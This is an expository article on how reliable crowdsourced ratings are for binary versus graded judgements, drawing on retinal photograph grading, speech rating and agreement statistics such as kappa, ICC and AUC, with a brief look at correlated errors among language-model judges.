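# Reliability of crowdsourced ratings for graded versus binary judgements

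## What raters are asked and how their answers are checked

Crowdsourced rating means asking many people without professional training to judge the same items, usually online and for small payments, and then combining their answers. Researchers use it to read medical images, score speech recordings and assess what AI systems write. Judgements may be binary (a choice between two answers) or graded (a position on a continuous line or a scale with more than two levels). The usual scores for binary and graded answers are not comparable, and a crowd can look worse at grading purely because of how the scores are calculated. This makes it harder to test the common claim that crowds detect well but grade badly.

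Crowd raters can judge a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in three ways. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels there (diabetic retinopathy) and cause loss of sight. Raters can say whether the eye is normal or abnormal, or they can grade it as normal, mild, moderate or severe. The grades on this ordinal scale have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from mild to moderate covers as much disease as the step from moderate to severe. Raters can also mark any point on a line from "healthy" to "severely diseased", which is called a visual analogue scale. The listening data in *Gendered speech development in early childhood* come from such a line: a double-headed arrow from "definitely a boy" to "definitely a girl", on which the software recorded the position of each click in pixels.

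A scale with several levels can measure a rater's confidence in a yes-or-no judgement instead of severity. In *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*, a study of an infectious eye disease, raters chose among four answers from definitely absent to definitely present, so an obvious but mild case should score high. Raters of AI output often pick the better of two answers (a pairwise preference), which is a binary judgement about a pair.

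### How a task runs

Brady, Villanti and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing*, posted retinal photographs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. Workers read two sentences explaining that they were looking at the inside of an eye and that the researchers wanted to label eyes as healthy or unhealthy with respect to diabetes. Six annotated examples appeared beside the photograph: one normal, one mild, one moderate and three severe, because severe disease takes the most varied forms. The researchers replaced the clinical terms "background", "preproliferative" and "proliferative" with "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Ten workers rated each photograph for 10 US cents each, making the total $1.10 per photograph with Amazon's commission. Only workers with at least 100 completed jobs and a 97% approval rate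 could take part.

In *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification*, Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2013) gave raters brief instructions and one example classification, which is about as much training as crowds usually get. In a trachoma study, researchers bought seven grades per image at five cents each.

Researchers have little control over who answers or how attentively. Some build checks into the task and discard raters who fail them. *Does the Use of Crowdsourced Listeners Yield Different Speech Intelligibility Results*, which used speech from 60 children, found that even after the strictest such check, crowd listeners gave intelligibility scores up to 7 percentage points lower than laboratory listeners. Workers also rate as many or as few items as they like, so each item tends to get a different small group of raters, and this affects which statistics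 researchers can use.

To combine the ten answers into one, Brady and colleagues tried both the mode (the most common answer) and the mean, coding the grades 0 to 3 and rounding the mean to the nearest grade. The two results can differ. If six raters choose moderate (2) and four choose normal (0), the mode is moderate but the mean is 1.2, which rounds to mild, a grade that no rater gave. Many crowdsourcing studies average their ratings, but Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, argue that a mean has no proper meaning on an ordinal scale, since the steps may be unequal, and would report only the mode or the median.

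### The reference standard

Researchers need an expert grade or a physical measurement to judge whether a crowd's answer is right. Brady and colleagues used the grades of two retinal surgeons, who settled their disagreements by discussion.

Experts also miss disease. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately on a five-level scale and then discuss every disagreement until all three agreed. Judged by those final grades, each specialist working alone had missed between 18% and 26% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had missed 12%. Some disagreements arose because dust spots resembled lesions. Others arose because the scale's written definitions did not settle whether the disease in some photographs was moderate or severe, and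 the specialists had to sharpen the definitions before they could agree. A crowd may make no more errors at such a boundary than a specialist would, and a five-level scale has four such boundaries, compared with one for a binary judgement.

### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is how consistent ratings of the same items are across raters or occasions, and validity is how closely they match the reference standard. Fifty raters can agree on a rating that differs from the reference standard, so high reliability does not establish validity.

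Averaged ratings can be highly reliable without measuring what raters were asked to judge. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013) photographed 46 students, then left each alone to take a five-minute test with a $100 prize for the best score. An experimenter watching through a one-way mirror saw 26 of them cheat by working after the timer rang. Fifty raters at another university, who knew nothing of this, scored the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Any two raters agreed only weakly, with a mean correlation of .20, but the average over all fifty was highly reliable, at .92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation between that average and actual cheating was .06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same raters did somewhat better on extraversion, where their scores correlated at .30 with the students'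 self-descriptions.

Reliability limits validity, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. In standard measurement theory, a rating cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. For the trustworthiness scores that limit was about .96, yet the scores had almost no accuracy. The faces case is not typical of social judgement, however. In *Consensus enables accurate social judgments*, Bjornsdottir et al. (2021) pooled 45 data sets and found that judgements were more accurate where raters agreed more. Agreement is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but a poor substitute for checking it. Harel, Hitchcock and colleagues (2016) measured validity and reliability separately in *Finding the experts in the crowd*, where crowds rated children's speech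 sounds on a visual analogue scale.

### Scores against the reference standard

Percent correct is the share of ratings that match the reference standard. It works for any set of categories and has no direct meaning for a mark on a line. Its weakness is that guessing earns points, and earns more of them when there are fewer categories. Suppose a rater knows the answer for half of the items and picks at random for the rest:

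| Categories offered | Correct by guessing alone | Correct if the rater knows half | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The rater's knowledge is the same in every row, but percent correct is 15 points lower with five categories than with two. The last column removes this difference by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by one minus the guessing rate. For four categories, this gives (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5.

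Correcting for guessing can also show that a drop in accuracy is real. In Brady and colleagues' experiment, individual raters were correct 81.3% of the time with two categories and 50.9% with four. The corrected figures are 63% and 35%, so guessing explains very little of the drop. However, the formula assumes that a rater who doesn't know the answer picks evenly among all the options. A rater who can see that an eye is diseased, but not how badly, guesses among three grades instead of four, and the formula accounts for this partial knowledge only crudely.

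Percent correct also depends on the mix of items. Twelve of Brady and colleagues' 19 photographs showed disease, so a rater who called every eye abnormal would have been 63% correct. For binary judgements, researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of diseased items that raters call abnormal, and specificity, the share of healthy items that they call normal. A rater who always answers "abnormal" has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. Researchers can calculate the same two numbers from graded answers by choosing a cutoff, such as counting mild, moderate and severe together as abnormal. With that cutoff, confusing mild cases with severe ones doesn't affect either number.

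Moving the threshold at which a rater switches from "normal" to "abnormal" raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. It needs a score with some spread, such as a mark on a line, a mean grade or the share of raters who voted "abnormal". If three diseased eyes get vote shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two healthy eyes get 0.6 and 0.2, then five of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy eye are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. For a single yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

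An AUC requires a binary reference standard, so researchers split a five-level standard at a threshold. Krause and colleagues, for example, computed one AUC for mild or worse disease and another for moderate or worse. The AUC also depends only on how the ratings rank the eyes, so a crowd that rates every eye one grade too severe can still have a perfect AUC.

### Measures of agreement

Cohen's kappa compares two columns of categories, which may come from two raters or from a crowd and its reference standard. It has the same form as the correction for guessing:

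kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each rater used each category. If two raters each call 5 of 100 eyes abnormal, and 2 of those eyes are the same, they agree on 94 eyes. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. If each had called 50 eyes abnormal and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would have been 0.88. Because kappa depends on how common the disease is, Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

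Plain kappa suits binary judgements and unordered categories. On a graded scale, it treats a small disagreement the same as a large one, so *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* recommends weighted kappa for scales with more than two levels. Plain kappa also tends to fall as levels are added. Weighted kappa gives partial credit, which shrinks as the ratings get further apart. On a five-level scale with linear weights, ratings one level apart earn 0.75 of full credit. With quadratic weights, they earn 0.94, and ratings two levels apart earn 0.75.

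The choice of weights can change the verdict on a crowd entirely. Here is an invented set of 100 photographs, with 20 at each level of the reference standard:

| Reference level | Crowd: 0 | Crowd: 1 | Crowd: 2 | Crowd: 3 | Crowd: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The crowd matches the reference exactly on 38 of the 100 photographs and is within one level on 94. The same ratings give a plain kappa of 0.23, a linear-weighted kappa of 0.58 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.80. Expert grades show a similar but less extreme pattern. When Krause and colleagues compared the specialists' majority vote with the final grades, only 1.5% of photographs differed by two levels and none by more, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.91. Counting answers within one level overstates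 how reliable raters are, because someone who answered "level 2" for all of the crowd's 100 photographs would be within one level on 60 but have a weighted kappa of zero.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, whereas Cohen's kappa compares only two at a time. Alpha also allows for missing ratings, which suits a crowd in which nobody rates every item. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that two unordered categories either match or don't, while on an ordinal scale the disagreement grows with the difference in rank. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found that treating ordered grades as unordered considerably underestimates their reliability. However, alpha doesn't distinguish a rater who is always one grade too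 harsh from one who is erratic.

The usual reliability measure for marks on a line, and for graded scores that researchers intend to average, is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that is due to real differences between items. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives an example with six measurements of spinal movement. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so with one rating per item the ICC is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. Averaging several independent ratings divides the error variance by their number, so four ratings would reduce it to 3.2 and raise the ICC to 0.75.

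Readers therefore need to check whether a study reports the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater or for the average of several. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports an ICC for the quality of AI-written answers of .52 for one evaluator and .77 for the mean of three. For relevance, the values were .15 and .35. Koo and Li's rule of thumb classes values below .5 as poor, .5 to .75 as moderate, .75 to .9 as good and anything higher as excellent, so the reliability of the quality scores was moderate for one evaluator and good for the mean of three. The .92 for judged trustworthiness was the reliability of the average of fifty people's scores, and one person's score had a reliability of about .20.

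Researchers must also decide whether rater severity, a constant tendency to score higher or lower than others, counts as error. An "agreement" ICC includes it as error, while a "consistency" ICC leaves it out. When every item has a separate set of raters, researchers cannot tell a harsh rater from a bad item, and the two versions become the same. If raters overlap even partly across items, the method of ten Hove and colleagues separates severity from the remaining error.

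An ICC also depends on how much the items vary. If the variance of the true values in Koo and Li's example had been 3.2 instead of 9.6, the same errors would have produced an ICC of 0.20. A crowd that rates only mild and moderate eyes will thus have a lower ICC than the same crowd rating the full range from healthy to severe, even if it rates them just as carefully.

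## Which errors disappear when raters are added

Adding raters removes errors that people make independently, such as careless clicks, because these tend to cancel out, but it does not remove shared errors, which push most raters in the same direction. Shared errors usually affect grades more than yes-or-no answers, because a small shift can put an eye in the wrong grade without changing whether it counts as diseased.

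### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. If an odd number n of raters judge independently, and each is right with probability p, then

P(majority right) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. Nine raters need at least five correct votes. If each is right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes add up to about 90%.

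Adding two raters changes the result only if the crowd is split by a single vote and both new raters side with the minority. When each rater is right 70% of the time, the new raters overturn a wrong majority 7/3 times as often as a right one, so a larger crowd is more accurate. On an item that each rater has only a 40% chance of getting right, the ratio falls to 2/3 and a larger crowd is less accurate. The last column of this table gives the corresponding result for averaged grades.

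| Raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | ICC of the mean if one rater's ICC is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 0.68 |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 0.79 |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 0.91 |

Raters' average accuracy isn't enough to predict how accurate a larger crowd will be. Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time on 60 easy photographs and 40% of the time on 40 deceptive ones, for an average of 70%. A majority of three would be right on 72% of the photographs, a majority of nine on 71% and a majority of 25 on 66%. The figure keeps falling towards 60%, because a very large crowd gets every easy photograph right and every deceptive one wrong.

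### Averaged grades

The standard result for graded ratings is a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It gives the reliability of the mean of n ratings from the reliability of a single rating:

ICC of the mean = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

If a single rating has an ICC of 0.30, averaging nine independent ratings leaves the 30% of variance due to real differences unchanged and divides the other 70% by nine, to 7.8%. Real differences then make up 30/37.8 of the remaining variance, so the ICC of the average is 0.79. Going from one rater to nine adds 0.49 to the ICC, but going from nine to 25 adds only 0.12.

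Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman-Brown formula by running the same crowdsourcing task twice. In each run, they collected 13 ratings of similarity in meaning for each of 353 word pairs. Agreement between the two runs was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with the mean of 13. Starting from 0.574, the formula predicts 0.946 for the mean of 13.

Condorcet's formula gives the validity of a majority vote, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula gives only the reliability of a mean. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent coefficient for the reliability of a majority vote. If a study compares a majority vote's 90% accuracy with a mean grade's ICC of 0.79, the gap is not evidence that crowds grade worse than they detect, because the two numbers measure different things.

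### Errors that raters share

Both formulas require raters to err independently on any given item. Suppose instead that each rater's error has variance s² and that the errors of any two raters on the same item have a correlation of r. Each error then has a shared part, identical for all raters, with variance r × s², and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging n raters divides only the private part by n:

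error variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is 0.2, nine raters leave an error variance of 0.29 s², compared with 0.11 s² for nine independent raters. Adding more raters cannot reduce the variance below 0.2 s², which is the variance that five independent raters leave.

If raters' errors have a correlation of r, n raters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent raters, which can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2, nine raters are equivalent to 3.5 independent raters, and fifty to 4.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

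In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much independent information is lost to shared errors when people answer questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common one, so the method misses any error that most people make. Ten answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies error correlations of roughly 0.16 to 0.08. The 4.0 came from the only task with two possible answers, so binary judgements are also subject to shared errors. Kohli drew the ten answers at random from each question's pool, so the estimates include only the correlation that arises because some questions are harder than others.

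Language models share more of their errors. Kohli found that nine models from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges on these questions. On one set, each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. The majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the votes had been independent, but it was right only 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

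Professional judges can agree closely too. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between experts' judgements from 0.60 for forecasts of advertising sales at *Time* magazine to as high as 0.97 for sports forecasts. These figures can't be used as r, because they are correlations between judgements, not errors, and even two experts who were always right would agree perfectly. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges agree because they weigh the same cues, and agreement rises when the cues are correlated. Crowd raters who see the same photograph, instructions and examples may well weigh the same cues, including misleading ones.

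Broomell and Budescu also present a formula that Hogarth derived in 1978 for the validity of a mean:

validity of the mean = √n × v / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here v is the average correlation between one rater's scores and the truth, and c is the average correlation between two raters' scores. As the number of raters n grows, the correlation between their mean rating and the truth approaches v/√c, which may be far below 1. In the experiment on judging trustworthiness from faces, c was about 0.20, and the average of fifty raters correlated 0.06 with actual cheating. By this formula, an unlimited number of raters would have raised the correlation only to 0.062.

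Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009) show in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* that correlation between votes lowers the chance of a correct result when the voting rule requires few votes, but raises it when the rule requires votes above a certain quota. For example, a screening service might clear an eye only if all nine raters call it normal. If each rater is right about a healthy eye 70% of the time, the service would clear 4% of healthy eyes if the raters were independent, and 70% if they always gave the same answer. With a simple majority, moving from independent raters to raters who always agree would lower the figure from 90% to 70%.

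A shared error can be the same for every item or vary between items. If all raters score every eye 0.7 of a grade too high, the ranking of the eyes stays correct, and a researcher with some reference grades can subtract the shift. If dust spots lead all raters to overrate only certain eyes, the ranking changes and subtracting one number does not fix it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose pairwise preferences help to train AI models (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). They suggest that stressful working conditions could push many of these raters' preferences in one direction, and point out that averaging would not remove such a shift even if the raters judged independently. They propose a test of this hypothesis but have not measured the shift.

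Errors that all raters make on particular items also inflate reliability. Suppose real differences between items account for 20% of the variance in single ratings, shared errors for 10% and private errors for 70%. An ICC counts the shared errors as real differences, because both shift all raters' scores for an item in the same direction. The single-rater ICC is 0.30 and the ICC for the mean of nine is 0.79, the same as in the table, but real differences make up only 53% of the variance in the mean. With an unlimited number of raters, the ICC would be 1, but a third of the variance in the mean would still be error.

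### One threshold or three

An error that raters share can harm their grades and their yes-or-no answers to different extents. Suppose each rater forms an impression of how diseased an eye is, on a continuous scale, and picks the category that contains it. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) uses a similar model, in which raters' impressions of the same item are normally distributed. A rater needs one threshold to separate normal from abnormal, but three to separate normal, mild, moderate and severe.

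Suppose the thresholds lie at 1, 2 and 3, and an eye has a true value of 1.5, in the middle of the mild range. Raters' impressions vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is realistic for a scale with steps of one. In *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, Pieper and Voran (2026) analysed 18 tests in which people rated the quality of speech, images or video from 1 to 5. Votes for the same item had an average variance of 0.64, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8.

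A rater calls the eye abnormal if the impression is above 1. That threshold is 0.5 below the true value, or 0.625 standard deviations, and 73% of a normal distribution lies above that point. To call the eye mild, a rater must have an impression between 1 and 2, which happens 47% of the time. The table also shows what happens if all raters read the eye 0.7 too high or too low (percentages are rounded):

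| Shared shift | Normal | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Any abnormal grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 47% | 24% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.7 too high | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% | 93% |
| 0.7 too low | 60% | 33% | 6% | 0.3% | 40% |

Without a shared shift, a large crowd gets both the disease and the grade right. If everyone reads the eye 0.7 too high, even more raters correctly call it abnormal, but "moderate" overtakes "mild". Adding raters then makes the crowd more likely to detect the disease but also more likely to choose the wrong grade. "Moderate" gets more votes than "mild" about 57% of the time with nine raters, 88% with 100 and 99% with 400. Using the mean instead of the most common answer does not help, because with grades coded 0 to 3 the expected mean is 1.7, which also rounds to "moderate". In practice, crowds grading medical images have drifted towards "moderate".

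A shift can cause more errors when there are more thresholds. If researchers take the median answer of a very large crowd, an upward shift of 0.7 makes that answer wrong only for items less than 0.7 below a threshold. If the true values are evenly distributed from 0 to 4, that is 17.5% of items when there is one threshold at 1, and 52.5% when there are three. The wrong grades would all be off by one level, so weighted kappa would penalise them much less than percent correct would.

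A shared shift can also move ratings across the threshold of a binary judgement. If all raters read the same eye 0.7 too low, only 40% of them call it abnormal. A majority of nine then misses the disease 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 misses it 98% of the time. Similarly, if most raters read a healthy eye just below the threshold as abnormal, a larger crowd would be more likely to raise a false alarm.

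Binary judgements are safer only for items far enough from the threshold. A crowd will look good at detection if a study uses clearly healthy and clearly diseased eyes, but the same crowd could look poor if the eyes are borderline. Part of the apparent difference between detection and grading may come from which cases researchers choose.

The way researchers define a task can shift raters' judgements in the same direction. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* explains that if a definition doesn't specify which features count, raters may include features the researchers did not intend, moving their average impression away from the intended quantity. For example, many untrained people judging eyes might count harmless marks as signs of disease. Adding raters with the same misunderstanding would not correct this error, but a clearer definition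 might.

Individual raters' tendencies to grade too high or too low do less harm than a shift they all share. If these tendencies average to zero across raters, they only add to the variance of the votes, as Pieper and Voran show, and adding raters reduces their effect. Statistical models can also estimate individual raters' errors and correct for them. Without reference grades, however, a shift shared by all raters looks the same as worse disease in every eye.

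### The ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings

Researchers often test an automatic scoring model by correlating its scores with mean human ratings. The means still contain some rating noise, so even a perfect model cannot reach a correlation of 1. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the highest correlation that a model could reach:

ceiling = √((variance of the mean ratings − average noise variance) / variance of the mean ratings)

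For each item, the noise variance is the variance among its ratings divided by the number of ratings, so the formula works even if some items have more ratings than others or raters disagree more about some items. When every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise, the ceiling reduces to the limit from standard measurement theory, the square root of the ICC of the mean. With a single-rater ICC of 0.30, this ceiling is 0.55 for single ratings and 0.89 for the mean of nine.

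Pieper and Voran derive the same limit. The variances they report for their 18 tests imply ceilings from about 0.86, in a test with an average of 3.5 votes per item, to 0.99, in one with 28. A model with a correlation of 0.85 would be close to the ceiling in the first test but well below it in the second.

The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the mean ratings of two similar groups of raters. Cumlin checked this on four data sets by splitting each set's raters in half and using one half to predict its correlation with the other. For a set of 4,974 speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The largest discrepancy was in another speech data set, where the predicted correlation was 0.258 and the actual one was 0.297.

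Cumlin then applied the method to DNSMOS Pro, a model that scores speech quality, using 2,500 clips with five human ratings each. The model's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.392, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.701. If the model had reached the same fraction of the ceiling on these clips as it did overall, its correlation would have been about 0.64. Noisier ratings therefore explain roughly half of the drop, and the model's own errors explain the rest.

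This ceiling applies to agreement with the crowd, which may differ from the truth. Cumlin assumes that raters' errors are uncorrelated for a given item, and Pieper and Voran assume that votes average out to the true quality, so neither method can detect shared error. In the earlier example, real differences account for 20% of the variance in single ratings and shared errors for 10%. The ceiling for the mean of nine raters would be 0.89, but a model that measured the true severity perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.73 with that mean. A model that also reproduced the raters' shared errors could reach 0.89 and would appear better.

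## Medical tests of disease detection and severity grading by untrained raters

Brady and colleagues made the most direct comparison of detection and grading, because their raters judged the same 19 retinal photographs in versions of the task with two, three and four categories. The three-category version merged mild and moderate disease. Four photographs appeared twice, and each appearance got ten ratings, for 230 ratings per version.

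| Categories | Individual ratings correct | Corrected for guessing | Most common answer correct | Time per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.3% | 63% | 17 of 19 photographs | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 64.4% | 47% | 12 of 19 | 51 seconds |
| 4 | 50.9% | 35% | 11 of 19 | 55 seconds |

Raters got worse with each added category, even after the correction for guessing.

When raters chose among four categories, the crowd's most common answer was right for all seven normal eyes, none of the four mild ones, one of the two moderate ones and three of the six severe ones. It was never "normal" for a diseased eye. Five of the eight errors were mild or severe eyes that the crowd called moderate.

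Raters detected disease in the four mild eyes but graded it poorly. In the binary version, between 85% and 100% of raters called each of these eyes abnormal. In the four-category version, no more than 20% called any one of them mild, which is worse than the 25% expected from picking a grade at random. Adding raters would only have made the wrong grade more certain. The crowd graded all four mild eyes too high and three of the six severe eyes too low, so subtracting a fixed amount from every grade would have improved the grades for the mild eyes but worsened those for the severe ones.

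The published grades for each photograph give a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76 between the crowd's four-category consensus and the reference standard across the whole set, but only 0.05 for the 12 diseased eyes alone. Twelve photographs are too few for a precise estimate, but nearly all of the apparent agreement comes from separating healthy eyes from diseased ones.

Asking for four grades didn't make detection worse. If mild, moderate and severe all count as abnormal, the four-category consensus was right for all seven normal eyes, and the binary consensus was right for five. This isn't good evidence that the longer scale improves detection, because the binary vote on the other two eyes was tied and the researchers counted ties as abnormal. Individual raters also recognised normal eyes about equally often in both versions (68% and 67%).

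The crowd missed none of the 12 diseased eyes in any version, but with so few eyes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Brady and colleagues also chose clear, high-quality teaching photographs. They warn that in real screening, raters would see some poor images and have to spot occasional mild disease among far more healthy eyes.

To find out whether larger crowds would grade better, the researchers bought 500 ratings for each of four photographs, one typical example per grade, and drew random groups of up to 50 raters. The AUC was 0.98 for telling healthy from diseased eyes but 0.63 for severity. It was 0.85 for identifying the moderate eye, 0.73 for the severe one and 0.57 for the mild one, because raters tended to call every abnormality moderate. The AUC usually stopped rising at 7 to 10 raters. However, with only one photograph per grade, another mild eye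 might have given a different result.

### Combining the grades and choosing the raters

The four-category ratings matched the reference standard on 11 of the 19 photographs when Brady and colleagues used the mode, but on only 5 when they used the mean. Much of the gap probably comes from the ends of the scale, where raters can err in only one direction. For example, raters who misjudge a healthy eye can only grade it too high, so their errors don't cancel out and can push the mean past the cutoff for mild disease.

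The researchers then ran three more batches, each keeping the changes from the one before. For the first, they added another normal eye to the examples and clarified the notes on what counts as abnormal, because raters had mistaken visible blood vessels beneath the retina for disease. For the second, they admitted only workers with at least 500 approved jobs and a 99% approval rate. For the third, they hired "Photo Moderation Masters", workers whom Amazon certifies for accuracy on image tasks, and raised the pay from 10 to 15 cents.

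| Batch | Correct by mode | Correct by mean | Normal eyes recognised, by mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 7 of 7 |
| Better examples | 8 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 4 of 7 |
| Stricter selection | 11 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 7 of 7 |
| Masters | 11 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 7 of 7 |

None of the changes improved on the original result when each photograph was scored by its most common grade. In the batch with better examples, three photographs had no single most common grade and counted as wrong, which is enough to explain the drop from 11 correct to 8.

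One rater in that batch gave consistently high scores. Without those scores, the mean would have been right on 8 photographs instead of 4. A single "severe" rating of a healthy eye adds 0.3 to the mean of ten ratings, which is more than half the distance to the cutoff for mild disease.

Stricter selection raised the mean's score to 10, and a repeat run confirmed this. But that only brought the mean close to the mode, so selection probably helped mainly by removing outliers, which have little effect on the mode. Masters cost $1.95 per photograph instead of $1.10 and graded no better.

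### Mild disease is also hard to detect

In 2013, Mitry and colleagues tested disease detection on 100 retinal photographs. Experts had classed 30 as normal, 60 as mildly abnormal and 10 as severely abnormal. Raters said whether each photograph showed anything absent from normal examples. The researchers tried four combinations of pay and required experience, and ran each twice with 20 raters per photograph.

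Individual raters detected at least 96% of the severe cases in every run, but only 61% to 79% of the mild ones. Majority votes detected all ten severe cases in every run and 58% to 96% of the mild ones. In one run, only two of the 20 raters called one mild photograph abnormal, so a larger crowd of similar raters would almost certainly have missed it too.

The most experienced workers, who had completed at least 5,000 jobs with 99% approval, had the lowest AUC in both trials. In the second trial, they correctly identified 96% of the mild cases by majority vote but only half of the normal eyes. Workers recruited at the same pay without an experience requirement correctly identified 68% of the mild cases and 97% of the normal eyes. The experienced workers evidently had a lower threshold for calling an eye abnormal.

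Professionals also find mild disease difficult to identify. Mitry and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.623 to 0.789 for experts identifying the earliest grade of diabetic retinopathy. Their own raters' AUCs on mild cases ranged from 0.656 to 0.784, although the two sets of photographs differed.

Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016), in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, reused the same photographs, 16 for practice and 84 for testing. Sixty-four raters made 5,389 judgements of whether an eye was healthy. The AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 in 2013, and the researchers attributed the improvement to the additional training.

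These AUCs are not comparable. The 2013 figures are consistent with single yes-or-no answers, for which the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In 2016 that average was 0.79 (from 87% and 71%), so the 0.93 must come from a score with more than two values, probably the vote share. Individual raters in 2016 were no better than those in the best runs of 2013.

One group of 20 raters had to score at least 80% on the practice photographs before starting. This group had the highest AUC, 0.94, but its majority vote correctly classified only 62.5% of the normal eyes. The vote shares ranked the eyes well, so the problem was mostly the threshold. Requiring more than a simple majority to call an eye abnormal would have reduced false alarms but missed some diseased eyes. Certified masters did no better than other workers, as in Brady and colleagues' experiment. Their AUC was 0.89, compared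 with 0.93 for ordinary workers without compulsory training.

### Grading speech

A study of children with cleft palate appears to show that crowds can grade severity. In *Transforming assessment of speech in children with cleft palate via online crowdsourcing*, Sescleifer, Francoisse and colleagues (2020) asked 68 raters to score hypernasality, the sound of too much air escaping through the nose, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The raters heard 16 clips of three children and could replay samples of speech at levels 0, 2 and 4. The crowd's mean scores for the children were about 2.6, 2.7 and 1.8, all within 0.5 of a speech-language pathologist's scores.

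Scoring within 0.5 of the pathologist was easy because the pathologist's scores ran only from 2 to 3. The pathologist gave the first child 2–3, the second 3 and the third 2, and the researchers treated the 2–3 as 2.5. A crowd that rated every clip 2.5 would also have been within 0.5 for all three children.

The scores for individual clips were much less accurate. For the child whom the pathologist scored 3, the crowd's means ranged from 1.78 to 3.49 depending on the phrase. Only 9 of the 16 clips had a mean within 0.5 of the pathologist's score for the child speaking, whereas scoring every clip 2.5 would have put all 16 within 0.5. Some of this variation may be real, since certain speech sounds reveal hypernasality more than others and the pathologist scored each child's speech as a whole. Even so, three children with such similar scores can't show whether a crowd can grade hypernasality.

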